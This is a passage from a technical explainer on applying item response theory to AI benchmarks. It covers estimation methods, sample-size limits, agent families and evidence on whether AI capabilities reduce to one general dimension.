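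$$L = \prod_i \int P(y_i \mid \theta)\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $y_i$ is agent i's row of results and φ is the normal density. The item estimates now converge as agents are added, and the method works for the 2PL and MIRT as well as the Rasch model.

R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin showed in 1981 how to do the calculation with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm replaces the normal curve with a grid of possible abilities (21 values in Truong and Koyejo's example) and alternates between two steps:

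- The expectation step calculates how probable each grid value is for each agent, given its results and the current item parameters.
- The maximisation step updates the item parameters. In the Rasch model, it makes each item's expected number of passes equal to the actual number.

For example, a grid of abilities −1, 0 and 1 might have starting probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the agent passes an item of difficulty 0, multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a pass at that ability, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives new probabilities of 13%, 50% and 37%.

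The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, although the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. Extra abilities add the most computation. With 21 values per ability, two abilities need 441 grid points and five need over four million. The assumption of random draws is also doubtful, because many AI systems are variants of the same base model.

### Sampling, variational and neural methods

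Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces many plausible sets of parameters instead of a single best one. A simple version repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current values. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior (the likelihood multiplied by the prior), and it accepts a change that halves the posterior with probability 1/2. The spread of the values sampled after a warm-up period measures the uncertainty of each estimate.

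Liao and colleagues used MCMC to estimate each of 70 language models' general ability and its separate offset on each benchmark. As in the bifactor model, the results alone can't determine how much of a model's performance to attribute to general ability and how much to the offsets, so priors centred on zero favour small offsets. They prefer MCMC to EM for this kind of statistical model because it can handle layered structures and measures uncertainty directly.

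MCMC is slow on large matrices because successive samples are similar, so it needs many of them. Averaging the samples also requires care with rotation, because if half of them put A's coding ability at 1.39 and the other half at its mirror image, −1.39, the average is 0.

Variational inference is usually faster. It approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, such as an independent normal for each parameter, and adjusts the means and spreads to match the true posterior as closely as possible. It can process the results in small batches, which suits large matrices. But independent distributions can't represent correlated errors, such as overestimating every ability and every difficulty together, and they usually understate the uncertainty.

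Neural estimators calculate the parameters with a network instead of storing each one separately. The network can still learn by maximising the likelihood of the training results. A network that takes the items' text as input, like JE-IRT's, can also calculate parameters for new items. The analyst has to choose the network's size and when to stop training, and a standard network gives no standard errors.

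### A faster method for large matrices

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) speeds up joint maximum likelihood for the 2PL by turning it into a series of least-squares problems. Because the log-likelihood's curvature is bounded, the algorithm can construct a quadratic function that equals the log-likelihood at the current estimate and never exceeds it elsewhere. Any step that raises the quadratic therefore also raises the likelihood.

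In practice, the algorithm gives each result a target logit:

$$t_{ij} = x_{ij} + 4\,(y_{ij} - p_{ij})$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the currently predicted logit. If the prediction is 50%, the target is 2 after a pass and −2 after a failure. The algorithm then fits $a_j\theta_i + d_j$ to the targets by updating the discriminations, the intercepts and the abilities in turn. Each update is a simple regression, with negative discriminations set to zero. The algorithm then recalculates the targets and repeats the cycle until the fit stops improving. An empty cell gets the current prediction as its target, so it doesn't influence the next update.

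Qu and colleagues tested the method on results from 2,211 language models on six benchmarks of 541 to 12,032 items each. It was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. The R package mirt, which uses EM, failed on four of the six benchmarks. Qu and colleagues attribute such failures to items with nearly constant or nearly identical results. They left the variational package py-irt out of this comparison because it had been much less accurate in their simulations.

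The paper covers only one ability. The published code includes a multidimensional version, but the authors say that rotation still poses theoretical problems. They also give no error bounds for the estimates.

The results can also depend on the starting values. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Qu and colleagues compared ability rankings from fits with narrower and wider ranges of starting values. Over 50 repetitions, the rank correlation averaged 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.36. These figures would be consistent with two repetitions in which one ranking was almost the reverse of the other. A sensible precaution is therefore to fit the model from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

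### Linking agents that took different tests

Shared items let us compare agents that took different tests. Suppose two laboratories fit Rasch models to different agents, and each sets its own agents' average ability to zero. If a shared item has a difficulty of 0.5 on the first laboratory's scale and −0.3 on the second's, adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty estimate from the second laboratory puts both sets of estimates on one scale. Fitting a single model to the combined matrix does this automatically.

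If two laboratories share no items and no agents, the results can't show which laboratory's agents are stronger, and any comparison depends on the priors. With K abilities, the axes must also match, which requires at least K shared items in theory and more in practice because the estimates are noisy. Shared agents can also link the results, and AI developers can often rerun an old agent on a new test.

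Adding one new agent is easier. Liao and colleagues first estimate the item parameters from an initial group of agents (calibration), then keep those parameters fixed and estimate only the new agent's ability (scoring). Scoring is an ordinary logistic regression and takes very little time.

### Why cells are empty

Results missing because of a random server failure make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. A likelihood fit also remains valid when software chooses each item based on the agent's earlier recorded results, because those results are part of the data.

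Gaps in the data can bias the fit when they depend on ability. Suppose developers submit only their strongest agents to a hard test and their weakest to an easy one. A marginal fit that assumes all the agents come from one population will place the two groups too close together and underestimate how much harder the hard test is. Estimating a separate average ability for each group can correct this if the tests share enough items.

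Missing results distort ability estimates more when they are missing because the agent failed. Suppose an agent passes five of ten equally difficult items, but the evaluator records three of its failures as gaps because they were timeouts. Its pass rate rises to five out of seven, and its estimated ability rises by 0.92 logits. No estimator can correct this without a model of why results go missing. If the agent is supposed to finish within the time limit, the evaluator should count timeouts as failures.

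### Averages and IRT with sparse data

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated how missing results affect rankings. The main experiment had ten agents, ten items and 100 trials for every observed agent-item pair. It varied the share of missing pairs from 0 to 70% and the difference between the hardest and easiest items from 0.5 to 5 units of ability, giving 150 combinations. Each combination had 15 datasets with pairs missing at random and 15 in which which pairs were missing depended on item difficulty. The paper compared simple averages with a 2PL model fitted by joint likelihood with priors.

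| Method | Gaps | Lowest average rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Random | 0.77 |
| Simple average | Depend on difficulty | 0.24 |
| 2PL | Depend on difficulty | 0.993 |

An agent with an ability of 2 on items of difficulty 1 has the same 73% pass rate as an agent with an ability of −0.5 on items of difficulty −1.5. The 2PL can distinguish the two agents if other agents link the two sets of items. When no data were missing, averages ranked the agents well even if the items differed greatly in difficulty.

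The 2PL had a large advantage in this test because Kang generated the results from a 2PL. He acknowledges this and says the method still needs validation on real data. The 100 trials per pair also made each pass rate far more precise than in a benchmark with one attempt per item. The simulation is good evidence that averages can fail badly when gaps depend on difficulty, but the 2PL's correlations would probably be lower than 0.993 on real data.

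### Checking the fit

A basic check is to sort the agents into groups by ability and compare predicted and actual pass rates on each item. If the strongest group passes an item much less often than predicted, that is the same kind of warning sign as a negative discrimination.

For the Rasch model, Andersen's likelihood ratio test makes a similar comparison for all the items at once. The analyst splits the agents into high and low scorers and estimates the difficulties separately in each group. If the Rasch model is right, the two sets of difficulties should differ only by chance. The test statistic is twice the gain in conditional log-likelihood from using separate difficulties. For two groups and 250 items, the analyst compares it to a chi-squared distribution with 249 degrees of freedom. The result is reliable only with many agents in each group, so it would mean little for the eleven agents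 of CWE-bench.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

An extra ability never worsens the best fit to the data used for fitting, even if it describes only noise. Two common criteria therefore add a penalty for the number of parameters q:

$$\text{AIC} = 2q - 2\ell, \qquad \text{BIC} = q\ln n - 2\ell$$

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is used to choose a model that predicts well, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is used to identify the true model and usually selects one with fewer parameters. Lower values are better for both.

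In the example with 100 agents and 34,000 items, going from one ability to two raises the number of parameters from 68,098 to 102,194. The model with two abilities has the lower AIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 34,096, which means lowering the log loss by more than 0.010 per result. For BIC, the log loss has to fall by more than 0.075 if n is the number of results (3.4 million), or by more than 0.023 if n is the number of agents (100).

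Neither criterion is very reliable here, because both assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and each new item adds three parameters. A marginal fit leaves the abilities out of q, which helps when there are many agents but makes little difference when most of the parameters belong to items.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the data with random noise. The analyst calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for the real data and for many random tables of the same size, then keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random tables. Each eigenvalue measures how much variation a factor accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation in a single score. With 100 agents and 25 unrelated benchmark scores, the largest eigenvalue is about 2 by chance. An older rule that keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above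 1 would therefore find several factors in noise.

Ordinary correlations between pass-or-fail items depend on the items' pass rates, so analysts often use tetrachoric correlations instead. These estimate the correlation between the continuous traits assumed to underlie two items' results. Parallel analysis can miss a real second factor when the first is very strong, because the first leaves little variation for the others.

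Cross-validation tests a model's predictions directly. The analyst hides some of the results, fits models with one, two, three or more abilities to the rest, and compares their log loss on the hidden results. Truong and Koyejo split the results at random into five parts and hide each in turn. They use the method to choose the strength of the priors, but it works equally well for choosing the number of abilities.

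Comparing models with different numbers of abilities on held-out data is fair only if the analyst tunes the priors separately for each number. A prior that suits a model with one ability may let a model with five abilities fit noise. An agent's repeated attempts at the same item must also all go in either the training data or the held-out data. If three of four attempts are in the training data, the model can predict the fourth largely from those three results.

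The analyst should hide results in a way that matches how people will use the model. Hiding random cells tests whether the model can fill gaps in a matrix where every agent and item has other results. To test whether it can predict an agent's performance on a new kind of task, the analyst has to hide all of that agent's results on a whole benchmark.

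## How many agents does a trustworthy fit need?

The number depends on what the fit is for. A dozen agents can be enough if the goal is only to rank them, provided they all attempt many items. Estimating one item's difficulty to within a quarter of a logit takes about 300 agents, and estimating its discrimination that precisely takes over 400. Even these figures assume independent agents with well-spread abilities, which AI data rarely have.

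### Few agents and many items

Human tests usually have far more test-takers than items. The Alberta mathematics test, for example, had 6,000 students and 35 items. AI data have far more items than test-takers. Zhou and colleagues had 12 language models and 41,871 items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 192 language models and 5,255 items, which they believe is the largest analysis of its kind for safety tests.

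The shape matters because each agent adds only one result per item. In the Rasch model, if the abilities are known, the standard error of an item's difficulty is

$$\text{SE}(b_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}$$

For an item of average difficulty and normally distributed abilities with a standard deviation of 1, this comes to about 2.2/√N logits for N agents. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, with the last column for a 2PL item whose true discrimination is 1:

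| Agents | Difficulty (logits) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±1.24 | ±1.49 |
| 100 | ±0.43 | ±0.52 |
| 300 | ±0.25 | ±0.30 |
| 1,000 | ±0.14 | ±0.16 |

With 12 agents, a fit would put two items 200 Elo points apart in the wrong order about 10% of the time, and it couldn't distinguish a discrimination of 1 from zero. Halving the error takes four times as many agents. Simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* show the same pattern in full 2PL fits, where the abilities are also unknown.

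Ability estimates are much more precise because each agent attempts many items. By the same formula, a benchmark of 1,000 items measures an agent's ability to within roughly ±0.14 logits, even if only a dozen agents attempt it.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, found this imbalance in real data. They had 17 language models grade students' short answers to science questions. Each answer was an item, which a model passed by giving the same label as the experts. When they split the answers into two halves and fitted each half separately, the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher. When they split the models instead, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at only 0.79.

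Refitting the model to results simulated from the original fit produced a typical error in difficulty of about 0.5 logits, close to the 0.53 that the formula gives for 17 agents.

### Skewed and clustered abilities

Many fitting methods assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, but the abilities of agents in a benchmark may not, because the agents are whatever systems someone chose to test. *Messier* (2026), which combines results from many agent benchmarks, reports a skewness of −0.98 for its fitted abilities, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. The negative value means the distribution has a long tail of weak agents.

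The spread of abilities matters because agents whose ability is close to an item's difficulty give the best estimate of that difficulty. If 98 of 100 agents pass an item, the standard error of its log-odds is 0.71, about the same as if four of eight passed. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which adds error estimates to Zhou and colleagues' neural method PSN-IRT, warns that estimates are least trustworthy for items with few contrasting results.

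Extra agents therefore help little if their ability is far from the items' difficulty. *Joint Estimation* fitted 2PL models to MMLU results from more than 6,500 language models, but 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items and 58 of the 100 college mathematics items still got a discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high-school government and politics. Among the remaining high-school mathematics items, the median difficulty was 2.3 standard deviations above the ability of the average language model, so most of the language models were probably guessing.

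Clusters of agents cause a different problem. Suppose half the agents have an ability of −2 and the other half an ability of 2. Each item then has only two pass rates, one per cluster, and a 2PL curve can pass through any two points. The data can't show whether the curve has the right shape between the clusters, so a prediction for an agent with an ability of 0 depends entirely on the 2PL formula.

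An analyst who can choose the agents can avoid some of these problems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks the available language models by overall capability, divides the ranking into equal intervals and takes one model from each, plus a few from the top and bottom. It concludes that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates.

That may be true for the spread of difficulties across a whole benchmark, but it seems optimistic for single items. The method uses each language model's success rate on an item, which can be more precise than a single result. If the Rasch model were exactly right, ten attempts by each of 12 agents would give as much information about an item as one attempt by each of 120 agents with the same spread of abilities. But an agent may find a particular item unusually easy or hard for its ability, and repeating the item measures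 that peculiarity more precisely instead of averaging it out.

### Agents from the same family

Language models that share a base model or training data tend to pass and fail the same items, even after allowing for ability. This breaks the assumption that agents are independent draws from a population. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models come from Alibaba, and four developers together supply 88. The list includes both GPT-4o mini and a dated version of it. When the researchers collected new results from 16 entries, two entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

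*Joint Estimation* plotted language models' estimated ability on the MMLU government and politics questions against the average probability they gave to the correct answer. Models derived from Mistral mostly fell on a separate curve. Their estimated ability differed from that of other models with the same average because they did well on different items.

A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the cost. With families of m agents, and a correlation of ρ between relatives' results on an item after allowing for ability, the effective number of agents is

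$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 agents form ten families of ten and ρ is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 27 independent agents. The margin of error for an item's difficulty rises from ±0.43 to about ±0.83 logits. A standard fit would still give the smaller margin because it treats all 100 agents as independent.

One check is to leave out each developer's agents in turn and see whether the results change. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did this with 122 language models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It measured an item's difficulty by its average score and its discrimination by the correlation between the item and the rest of the test. Both stayed relatively stable, which suggests that no single developer's models had much influence on them, but these measures are easier to estimate than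 the parameters of a 2PL or 4PL model.

### Testing the fitting methods on simulated benchmarks

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well common fitting methods work on data of this kind. They generated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks. They then fitted these matrices with four tools that recent benchmark studies had used: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator of the PSN-IRT type.

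The study covered 18,000 simulation conditions. Because the researchers knew the true parameters, they could check how accurately each method ranked agents, predicted performance and estimated item characteristics, and whether it could handle the matrix at all.

The classical methods, which statisticians developed for human tests, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale to large benchmarks could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when the agents were few or their abilities weren't normally distributed. An analyst with a large benchmark may therefore have to use a scalable method and check its results carefully, for example by fitting a classical method to a random subset of the items and comparing the results.

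Cong and colleagues found stable abilities with only 17 agents. Their result probably differs from the finding about rankings because they used an extended Rasch model, which has no discriminations to estimate. In a 2PL, errors in the estimated discriminations can change the ranking.

The simulation by Jiang and colleagues may even be too kind to the methods, because it generated its results from IRT models.

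### Items that split the agents perfectly

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from a few agents because some items will separate them perfectly by chance. Suppose six agents have abilities of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The three weaker agents fail an item and the three stronger ones pass it. With the difficulty at 0, the probability of these six results depends on the discrimination:

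| Discrimination | Probability of the six results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 20 | 99.99% |

The probability keeps rising as the curve gets closer to a vertical step, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the discrimination goes to infinity. But in the first row, an ordinary item with a discrimination of 1 produces this pattern 16% of the time. In a benchmark with 1,000 such items, about 160 would look infinitely discriminating. With two agents at each ability instead of one, the chance of a perfect split falls to 2.6%.

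With the discrimination prior from the previous section, the estimate for this item is about 1.4 instead of infinity. The item still counts as more discriminating than average, but six results are too few to produce an extreme estimate.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the benefit of priors on two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. They split the language models at random into two halves and fitted a 2PL to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten splits:

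| Benchmark | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the best items therefore came from which agents happened to be in the sample. Building a short test from the items with the highest discrimination estimates also selects those most overestimated by chance.

Part of the improvement with priors arises because they pull the estimates in both halves towards the same typical value, which makes the two halves agree more. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would give 100% retention but no information about the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, so those priors weren't that strong. A stricter test would check whether the priors improve predictions for agents left out of the fit.

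### Which conclusions survive a small sample

Broad rankings of agents are the safest result. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated ability correlated at about 0.99 with the plain average score across 47 language model configurations. The overall order was stable after a single run, but the largest changes between runs were about as big as the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard. *GIM* therefore recommends several runs when small differences matter.

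Predicted average scores also stay fairly accurate, because errors on different items partly cancel. If the predicted pass rate for each item is off by ten percentage points, and the errors are independent, the predicted average over 250 items is off by only about 0.6 percentage points. Errors that many items share, such as those caused by a family's strength in one subject, don't cancel this way.

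Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested such predictions on new agents. They estimated the item parameters from three quarters of their language models, then gave each of the remaining models about ten items chosen to suit its estimated ability. On three benchmarks, the predicted full scores had 18% to 34% less error than predictions from ten random items, and the rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Well under 200 agents were therefore enough to estimate item parameters for these predictions. But with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

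Estimates for single items are much less reliable, and extra item parameters make them worse. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a 4PL to results from about 170 language models, it had a lower likelihood than the 3PL on several benchmarks. Since the 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case, the fitting algorithm must have failed to find the maximum.

The number of dimensions is also uncertain. With 134 language models and 5,055 items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found strong evidence against a single ability, but different criteria gave different numbers of abilities. BIC was best with two, while AIC was still improving at four, the most they tried. Parallel analysis gave two, three or up to 22, depending on the version. The researchers treat "at least two" as the reliable conclusion. Small samples can therefore show that one ability is too few without showing how many are needed.

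### Getting more from the available agents

Some language models output a probability for each answer option, which contains more information than a pass or a failure. The simulations in *Joint Estimation* started with 100 agents that had only pass-or-fail results. Adding 50 agents with probabilities made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 agents with pass-or-fail results.

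This advantage depends on the simulated probabilities being less noisy than passes and failures, and on both kinds of result having the same average. The second assumption failed in the real MMLU data, where pass-or-fail results tended to give higher ability estimates for the 22 language models that had both kinds. A language model that puts a 60% probability on the right option scores 1 in the pass-or-fail data and 0.6 in the probability data. Many commercial systems also don't report probabilities.

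Pooling results from several laboratories is another way to get more agents, but it requires the laboratories to publish more than average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that every benchmark study should publish four things:

- the content of each item
- the test conditions, including the exact input and the settings of the language model
- each response
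- the score for each response

The paper comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 language models to over 160,000 items. Even there, each dataset has responses from only 11 to 252 models.

Item-level data can also show what an apparent ability really is. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, asks questions such as which animal a wolf is afraid of. A factor analysis of the results in OpenEval sorted the items into three clusters that matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The differences between language models therefore partly reflected which animals they tended to name rather than how well they reasoned, and average scores could not have shown this.

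The main objection to publishing items is that they can end up in training data. The paper suggests keeping some items private, restricting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication. A lab could also publish the response matrix with item numbers but no item text. Readers could then refit an IRT model but couldn't check whether a suspicious item had a wrong answer key.

The other objection is the extra work of converting, checking and storing the data. Laboratories already have the responses, so they don't need to rerun anything. A shared format reduces the work, but a common archive still needs long-term funding and maintenance.

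### Checks for readers of an IRT study

- Count the agents again after merging near-duplicates, such as dated versions of one language model. If one developer supplies a large share, look for a fit without its agents.
- Compare the distribution of abilities with the distribution of difficulties. Claims about very hard items need agents strong enough to pass some of them.
- For any item that the study discusses individually, look for the number of passes and failures and a margin of error.
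- See whether the researchers state their priors and whether the conclusions hold with weaker ones. A very high discrimination from a fit without priors is probably an accident.
- Look for a split-half test that divides the agents, since dividing only the items says little about item parameters. Splitting by family is stricter than splitting at random.
- Check that the fit converged and that a richer model never has a lower maximum likelihood than a simpler one it contains.
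- Look for a simulation with the same numbers of agents and items, and see how closely the method recovers the true values.
- If the study claims several abilities, see whether different criteria agree on the number and whether the same abilities appear when the researchers leave out some of the agents.

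## Are AI capabilities one-dimensional?

AI capabilities are approximately one-dimensional when measured by the average benchmark scores of AI systems released over several years. One dimension accounts for between about half and 90% of the variation in these scores, depending on the study. The remaining differences are small, but they aren't all noise, and a single scale clearly fails when it includes people as well as AI systems. Even where one dimension fits well, it doesn't have to correspond to one underlying ability, because many separate abilities can improve together.

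### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt at a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per AI system. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict the score of agent m on benchmark b as

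$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where C is the agent's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is the 2PL with a whole benchmark in place of an item and an average score in place of a pass or failure. A steep slope suggests that a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so agents move quickly from failing most of them to passing most of them.

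Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results on single items are often unavailable. This let them include 179 language models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores covering about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. But the results depend on how designers group items into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves, for example, doubles its weight without changing any answers. Averages also hide reversals in model rankings within a benchmark, like the one between OpenBuddy and Smaug on BIG-Bench Hard.

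The original version used least squares and set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, uses MCMC and fixes the scale with two language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two therefore have no margin of error, and every other agent's margin describes its position relative to them. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how much slopes can differ:

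| Agent's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. But like any 2PL model with positive discriminations, the index predicts the same order of agents on every benchmark.

### How well one number fits

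Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe an AI system's capabilities. They used one to see how well the simplest model would work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25, 71%. They fitted the model to these same scores, so the figures make it look somewhat better than it is.

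A more demanding test used data from outside the index. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the language models that METR had measured. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. When scores on a single benchmark replaced capability as the predictor, the median was 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

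So the index predicts time horizons better than a typical benchmark does. But both capability and time horizons have risen steeply over the years, so the index could predict the trend without predicting most of the differences between language models released in the same month.

Some of the misfits follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

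### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI also found evidence for one dimension without relying on the index's formula. It compared 17 benchmarks directly and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If maths and coding depended on largely separate abilities, that gap should be much wider.

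Some of these correlations use data from as few as five language models. With five models, the rank correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation for a single pair is weak evidence, although the median over many pairs is steadier. The index correlates with its benchmarks at a median of 0.90, but that is partly circular because the index is calculated from them.

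The range of release dates is a bigger problem, as Epoch AI points out. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Suppose maths and coding ability correlate at only 0.3 among agents from the same year, and each has a standard deviation of 1 within a year. If the yearly averages of both rise together, with a standard deviation of 2 across the whole pool, the pooled correlation is

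$$\frac{2^2 + 0.3}{2^2 + 1} = 0.86$$

The progress shared by all agents therefore hides most of the difference between the two abilities.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for the same pattern in language models. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, and each later one captures the most of what remains.

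The first component captured 90% of the variation in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. To remove the effect of general progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed the deviations. The first component still captured 77%, so progress over time doesn't explain most of the general factor. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks, reported 66%.

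These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the number of tests. If K tests all correlate at r, the first component captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five completely unrelated tests would therefore give 20%, and more in a small sample, where chance adds to the first component.

Krakauer also compared periods, this time with four benchmarks:

| Release dates | Language models | First component |
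|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived, though he concedes that four language models are too few to confirm it. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance. Pooling models from a long date range can also obscure a decline. When he added the language models one at a time in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance, although its share was lower in the two later periods taken separately.

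### The second component

The clearest evidence of a second dimension among AI systems comes from the data behind the index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to benchmarks created since 2023 and language models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive, and the largest were fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), with Aider polyglot (programming) at 0.29.

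The first principal component explains half the variance, which is less than the earlier correlations suggest. If about 40 benchmarks all correlated with each other at 0.73, it would explain 74%. The newer benchmarks probably cover models from a narrower range of release dates, which would lower the correlations between them.

The second component was only slightly larger than parallel analysis would expect from noise, and the rest were no larger than noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

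| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer's graphical interface | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a real computer system | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

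A high value on this component means that a language model does better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than its general capability would suggest. The component is nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five highest values all belonged to versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest all belonged to OpenAI models, so it could equally be named after them.

Epoch AI takes the component seriously despite its borderline size because it matches Anthropic's known focus on agents and coding. That is reasonable, but related language models tend to share their peculiarities, so a component that separates two developers' products isn't necessarily a distinct ability. Filling in each missing score with the average from the five most similar language models may also have affected the component by strengthening existing resemblances.

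The correlations that remain after removing the first component are also easy to overinterpret. Krakauer removed it from his five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights on that component, so each agent's five remainders add up to about zero. That alone makes the average correlation about −1/4.

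The two clearly positive correlations are between MATH (competition problems) and GPQA, at 0.59, and between GSM8K and HumanEval (short programs), at 0.53. They may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, although parallel analysis of the scores with the time trend removed didn't support a second component.

### An audit of MMLU

Average scores can also hide separate abilities within a benchmark. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) looked for such abilities in the results of 1,000 open-weight language models (downloadable by anyone) on MMLU's 14,042 items. They represented each model with one ability for the 19 science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects and another for the other 38, following the benchmark designers' grouping of the 57 subjects.

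STEM and non-STEM ability correlated at 0.965. A separate estimate, based on scores from equally long sets of STEM and non-STEM items and corrected for measurement error, was 0.977 (interval 0.974 to 0.980). Both are below 1, so the two abilities aren't quite identical.

Paquin and Jain also held out 5% of the results before fitting. The model with two abilities predicted the held-out results better than the model with one, and the gain was more than eight times its standard error. But the total gain in log-likelihood was 243.6 over 703,696 results, or about 0.0003 per result. On average, adding the second ability raised the probability the model gave to the actual result by about 0.03% in relative terms. With this much data, even an improvement this small can be statistically significant.

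Scoring the two abilities separately matters more for a few language models. The abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5% of the language models, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations higher in STEM. Someone choosing a model for scientific work might therefore want the separate scores. Of the 50 best models on MMLU overall, 11 were outside the top 50 for STEM. Most of that turnover probably comes from STEM having fewer items, because random sets of the same number of items displaced about seven models.

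Paquin and Jain claim much more in their abstract, namely that MMLU mainly measures factual recall rather than reasoning. The split by subject can't establish this because, as they note, college biology counts as STEM but needs a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM but needs inference. Recall and reasoning could be more distinct than the two groups of subjects are.

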